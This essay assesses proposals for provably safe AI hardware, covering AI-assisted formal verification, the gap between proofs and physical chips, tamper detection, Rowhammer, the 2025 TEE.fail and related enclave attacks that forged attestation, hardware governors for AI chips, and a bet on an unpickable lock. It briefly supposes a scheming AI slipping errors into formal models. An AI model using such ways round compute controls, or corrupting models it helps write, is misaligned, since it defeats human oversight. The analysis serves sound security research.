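Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that automated theorem proving seemed to be in a "pre-revolution stage", and they were right. By 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major theorems, and proving things about software took much less work than before. The seL4 kernel shows how much work it used to take. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, according to Zhang et al. (2026) in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They developed an AI prover for seL4 that had a success rate of about 54 percent in one test. A few months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better at software proofs than systems with purpose-built strategies.

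The most impressive result for premise 2 comes from MIT. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, AI agents helped to verify the whole of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use, in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof about 1.6 million. One of its consequences is that if a user types "echo hello world", the only thing the system can print in response is "hello world", barring a few listed errors. Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in it. It also proves several things that seL4 takes for granted:

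| | seL4 | Kaashoek and Zeldovich (xv6) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler output | proved on some types of processor | proved |
| Assembly and start-up code | assumed | proved |
| Managing the hardware that translates memory addresses | assumed | proved |
| Devices that write directly to memory | assumed absent or harmless | disk controller included in the model |
| Secrets do not leak | proved, except through timing | not covered |
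| The hardware matches its model | assumed | assumed |

The hardware model for xv6 includes power cuts at any moment, so a proof can cover some physical failures once people have thought of them. The model does not include memory that changes by itself. The description of the processor core came from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard for this type of processor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in that too. The model describes how any such processor should behave, but they do not prove that a particular chip behaves that way.

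A smaller case shows what can happen when an assumption is false. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten the compression library zlib in the language Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any input below one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent then attacked the code with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. When a program requested *n* bytes of memory, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. For the largest possible *n*, 2^64 − 1, the sum overflowed to 23, so the program could write far beyond the space it had. The proof was valid, but it assumed a correct runtime. The agent also found a way to crash the program through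 a file parser that nobody had verified.

The evidence for chip designs is older and more modest. A hardware specialist who commented on Dickson's post wrote that engineers use formal verification on small parts of a chip and random simulation on the whole. The specialist's example was a 2023 proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly, which took a computer seven and a half hours. Omohundro expects AI to extend such proofs to entire chips by formalising the reasons designers already have for thinking their designs work. The xv6 example makes this seem plausible, though it concerns software rather than chips.

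Limitation 4, that major help from AI must wait for superintelligence, now looks wrong for attacks on software, which Tegmark and Omohundro count among the paths to disaster. But Dickson put the bottleneck in modelling and specification, where AI has done less. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to lay out the overall plan in substantial detail, and they were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura likewise expects the remaining effort to go into writing specifications and models. And a processor is fairly easy to model because, unlike the human body, it was designed by people who wrote down what it should do.

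Dickson claims that Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this problem, but he stretches the quotation. They wrote that humans are the only species that can do "this" fairly well, and he inserts "formal modeling" in place of "this". They were discussing whether an AI could turn its own knowledge into code, and they then suggested having a second AI analyze the first one's internals.

Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling as they have sped up programming, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising consequences of it. She would keep people in charge of the result, because a mistaken or scheming AI could introduce errors. Proofs don't need this precaution, because a small checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. Models have no such checker, so if an AI writes that a memory cell keeps its value up to 90 degrees, someone still has to heat one to test the claim.

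## Whether the real machine matches the proof, and physical attack

Even if engineers have tested enough memory cells by heating them to trust the physical assumptions about a properly made chip, anyone who relies on a provable contract still has to know that the chip in the data centre was properly made and that nobody has altered it since. This is premise 4, and checking the proof doesn't establish it.

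Under Limitation 5, Dickson discusses whether the real machine matches the proof. He is responding to Dalrymple and colleagues, who say that proof certificates would let several parties check an AI system with minimal trust in each other. Mathematicians can check each other's theorems that way because everything they need is on the page. Dickson gives the example of a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof of its good behaviour. Even if a computer has confirmed every step, the proof doesn't show that the actual machine is the one it describes, free of defects and back doors (hidden ways around the rules).

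To find out whether the machine matches the proof, the buyer has to open it. Dickson thinks a complete inspection may be impossible in practice, since the inspector would need the full hardware and software designs and the skill to take the machine apart down to its smallest pieces. That much access also creates security risks, because an inspector who knows the design well enough to find a back door would know where to add one. Dickson adds that the inspections would have to be continuous. He doesn't say why, but one good reason is that somebody could alter the machine after the inspectors leave.

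Inspectors could instead take apart a random sample, though this would destroy the chips they examined, and they would have to infer the condition of the rest. If 1 percent of a large batch of chips has a back door, a sample of 300 will include at least one bad chip with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a good check on a factory, but it works poorly against an adversary who has doctored one chip out of 10,000, because the same sample would include that chip only 3 percent of the time.

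Dickson points out that even if a chatbot company supplies a proof, users can't inspect the system they are using, so they can't tell whether the proof describes it. Somebody would have to inspect the company's hardware, source code and software tools, and he doubts that the leading AI labs would agree to that.

Dickson overlooks attestation, which is designed to let remote users check what program a chip is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When a user asks what the chip is running, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof. The user doesn't have to inspect the machine, but does have to trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of the key. If attestation works, Dickson is wrong that remote users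 have no way to tell what a machine is running.

Omohundro's answer is to keep trustworthy records. In the discussion of the ship that hit the Baltimore bridge, a commenter said a ship is safe only if engineers design it well, managers don't cut safety features, shipwrights follow the design, the operator maintains it, and nothing too unusual happens during its lifetime. The commenter thought proofs would help mainly with the design, which is rarely where things go wrong. Omohundro agreed about today's world, but he expects robots to take over much of the physical work and every machine to have a "digital twin", a detailed computer model, with formal rules governing the machine from raw materials to maintenance. This would make many kinds of fraud harder, but inspectors would also have to check that each record belongs to the machine actually installed, such as the generator on a ship.

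### Remedies for tampering

Dickson's argument about defects and hidden flaws in a machine as delivered can be naturally extended to an owner who deliberately attacks the chip, because a company that wants to run a forbidden program on a contract-checking GPU usually has the GPU in its building.

Tegmark and Omohundro saw this problem a year before Dickson wrote. They say that the security of their system depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they list provable tamper detection, provably valid sensors and chips that are easy to inspect among their unsolved problems. They also cite a 2016 analog back door that used a tiny capacitor hidden in a chip. A rarely used instruction gradually charged the capacitor until it opened a way past the chip's protections. Proofs about the chip's digital circuit would not have revealed the back door, because the capacitor was not part of that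 circuit.

They propose to prevent such attacks with provably protected manufacture and then a secure record of where the chip has been. But a factory is also a physical system, with its own machines and staff, so a proof that it makes chips that haven't been tampered with needs a premise 4 about the factory. Omohundro gave a similar example in the comments on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*. Mechanical engineers have good models of steel beams, but an adversary who interferes with steelmaking can produce beams that the models don't describe. His solution is for the formal models to include the ways their assumptions could fail.

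For a chip already in use, the main remedies are to detect tampering and erase the chip's keys (zeroization). Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a device with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would specify when the device should warn the rest of the network and when it should erase its keys. Similarly, a laboratory might destroy dangerous biological material if someone broke in. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy can wreck any device, so they aim to leave the attacker with a useless one.

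Erasing the keys achieves this only if the device can't work without them. If the synthesizer that makes only signed sequences checks signatures on a separate chip, and its pumps and valves would run just as well under a different controller, the owner loses nothing when the chip wipes itself. Omohundro told Dickson that the protection has to be part of the device's core operation. He is right, but this makes the task much larger than designing one secure chip.

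The sensors also depend on physical assumptions. The sensor must work and have power when the attack comes, the attack must disturb something that the sensor measures, the signal must reach the memory that holds the key, and the erasure must finish before the attacker can read the key. A second sensor can monitor the first, but then the designer has to justify the same assumptions about the second. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors. If each of three sensors misses an attack 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, all three miss it 1 time in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker knows a trick that defeats all of them, the chance of missing the attack is at least 1 in 1,000, however many sensors of that kind the designer adds.

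More sensitive sensors also cause more false alarms. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, if each chip wipes itself by mistake only once a century, the operator still loses about three chips a day. The operator will therefore want less sensitive sensors, which make an attack easier. An enemy might also set off the sensors on purpose, and Tegmark and Omohundro warn that zeroization could be used to shut down other people's machines.

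Tamper detection is still useful, because "nobody can open this case without breaking a wire" is much easier to test than "nobody has altered this chip". But the chain of sensors always ends in a claim that people have tested but not proved. Tegmark and Omohundro would like "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack". Such a proof would need axioms that include a complete list of physically possible attacks, or a model of physics detailed enough to derive the list. One commenter, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, was doubtful for a related reason. The commenter wrote that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler notions of security, and still find that a proof was wrong or proved the wrong thing.

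### Rowhammer

Some attacks exploit the physics of a chip without anyone touching it. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer. Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges in rows of cells, and a program that repeatedly accesses certain cells can flip bits in nearby rows. An attacker can use this to extract secret keys. The program performs only operations that the digital model of the chip allows, but they break the model's assumption that a memory cell keeps its value. A sensor on the case would not detect the attack.

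Omohundro says the problem has grown worse as manufacturers have packed memory more densely, and attackers keep finding ways around the fixes. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to show that graphics cards used for AI are vulnerable too. They only had to run a program on the card to flip bits in its memory, which could ruin the accuracy of an AI model stored there. Nvidia advised switching on error correction.

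Omohundro thinks only formal methods have a chance of solving the problem. Ideally, manufacturers would make memory that provably matches its digital model. For the flawed chips already in use, he wants a formal model of the memory's electrical behaviour, a provable description of every access pattern that causes errors, and AI that rewrites programs so they never produce those patterns.

Rewriting honest users' programs won't stop an attacker, who writes his own. But the idea fits a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code, since each program could be required to come with a proof that it avoids the dangerous patterns. This rule is about what the program itself does, so premise 1 is not much of a problem. The difficulty is the electrical model, which would have to be right about every memory chip that the GPU might contain, including the worst one in the batch after years of use. If someone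 discovers a new dangerous pattern, the GPU is vulnerable to it even though every earlier proof remains valid.

### Attacks on secure chips in 2025

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro mentioned two examples of secure hardware already on sale, Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Both are protected areas where a chip can keep secrets from the rest of the computer. In server chips, engineers call such an area a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the versions from Intel, AMD and Nvidia are designed to keep data private and computations correct even when an attacker controls all the software on the machine. Companies have used them to train proprietary AI models.

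In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these products. One, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. It used a circuit board costing less than 50 euros, placed between the processor and its memory, to reach data that Intel's and AMD's chips should have protected. The attacker needed only the limited physical access to the server that a maintenance worker might have, and left no trace. The researchers said there was no easy fix, because the weakness is in how the hardware encrypts memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also defeated SGX through the memory, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the two attacks at between $50 and $1,000.

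Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by the WireTap researchers and colleagues, extended the attack to the current type. The attacker also needed control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has. The attack disproved the assumption that someone who watches encrypted data travel to and from memory learns nothing useful. A proof that the chips encrypt memory as designed would not have helped, because the weakness was in the design.

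The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, the researchers could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs and run AI programs that appeared to be protected but weren't. This case matters most for Dickson's chatbot, because the distant user receives a valid but worthless signature.

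The makers don't accept that they broke a promise. Intel repeats in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Keysight agrees that the threat models for these products have always excluded physical attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The makers' documents do exclude physical attacks, but the selling point of these products is that customers need not trust the cloud provider, which has the servers in its building.

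The exclusion is fatal for provable contracts, because the contract is meant to bind the GPU's owner. The price of the attack equipment is no obstacle, since a single GPU for AI can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The TEE.fail researchers noted that earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. Anyone who used that figure to argue that attacks would be too expensive would have overestimated the cost by a factor of more than 100.

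Tegmark and Omohundro can fairly reply that these chips are not what they proposed. Nobody had proved anything about the chips' physical security, and Omohundro had told Dickson that he wanted something like Apple's enclave "with provably effective tamper sensing". A commenter on Schneier's post similarly said that protecting a whole system against physical threats would take the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, which banks and others use to guard keys. Another commenter considered soldering the memory in place, but objected that an enclave has no reasonable way to attest that its memory is soldered. The chip would need a sensor to check this, and the designer would have to trust the sensor.

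### Designs that promise less than proof

People trying to build something like a contract-checking GPU have mostly aimed for less. In July 2024 the non-profit Atlas Computing (2024) announced a three-month project to prototype "Hardware Enabled Governors", which it compared to the international inspectors who keep track of uranium. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a more detailed design that Ammann and Dalrymple helped develop. It puts a second processor next to the AI chip to check that each use obeys the agreed rules, and surrounds both with a secure enclosure that responds to tampering. The rules can change later, much as a meta-contract would allow.

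Formal verification can be used in such a design because the software on the second processor can be small enough to verify. The enclosure's security depends on engineering and testing. The enclosure can make tampering expensive and likely to leave evidence, which may be enough if the owner is a company that fears losing its licence. It offers much less protection against a government that has seized the chips and doesn't care who finds out.

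Location checks come closer to a proof from physics. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested a GPS module, but GPS receivers rely on faint radio signals that other people can imitate. A trusted server can instead send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

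This is the kind of guarantee that Omohundro hopes to get from the laws of physics, but it shows only that something holding the chip's secret key is within 1,500 kilometres. It shows that the chip itself is within that distance only if nobody has copied the key, and TEE.fail extracted keys of this kind.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

People have bet money on one part of this dispute. In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested several projects, including a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Engineers would model locks and the methods for picking them, then verify human designs or have AI produce new ones. Omohundro's starting point was that today's locks sense the shape of the key and check it in the same place, which lockpickers exploit. He would separate the two functions and leave nothing within reach of the keyhole that reveals the correct key.

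Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, considered the lock an excellent test of the whole approach. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes what a specification describes, what an implementation does and what happens in reality, and says that each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. A lock is a small object with all of these gaps. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt the project, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. Omohundro replied that he was not into betting. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

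| Deadline | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or there are fewer than three matching copies | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts make credible attempts to pick the lock and fail | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Someone picks the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock | Each gives half his stake to charity |

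The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock may study it in advance. The terms don't define picking. One commenter suggested agreeing on a definition first, and asked whether it would include using a custom-built device that did something mechanically surprising. Another answered that any definition would have unforeseen loopholes, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. The bettors left disputes to a member of the team that runs LessWrong, so even for a lock, premise 1 depends on somebody's judgement.

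At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9 percent. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will reflect how much effort people put into provable hardware and provide little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. The first deadline is 31 December 2026, and the deadline for trying to pick the lock is a year later.
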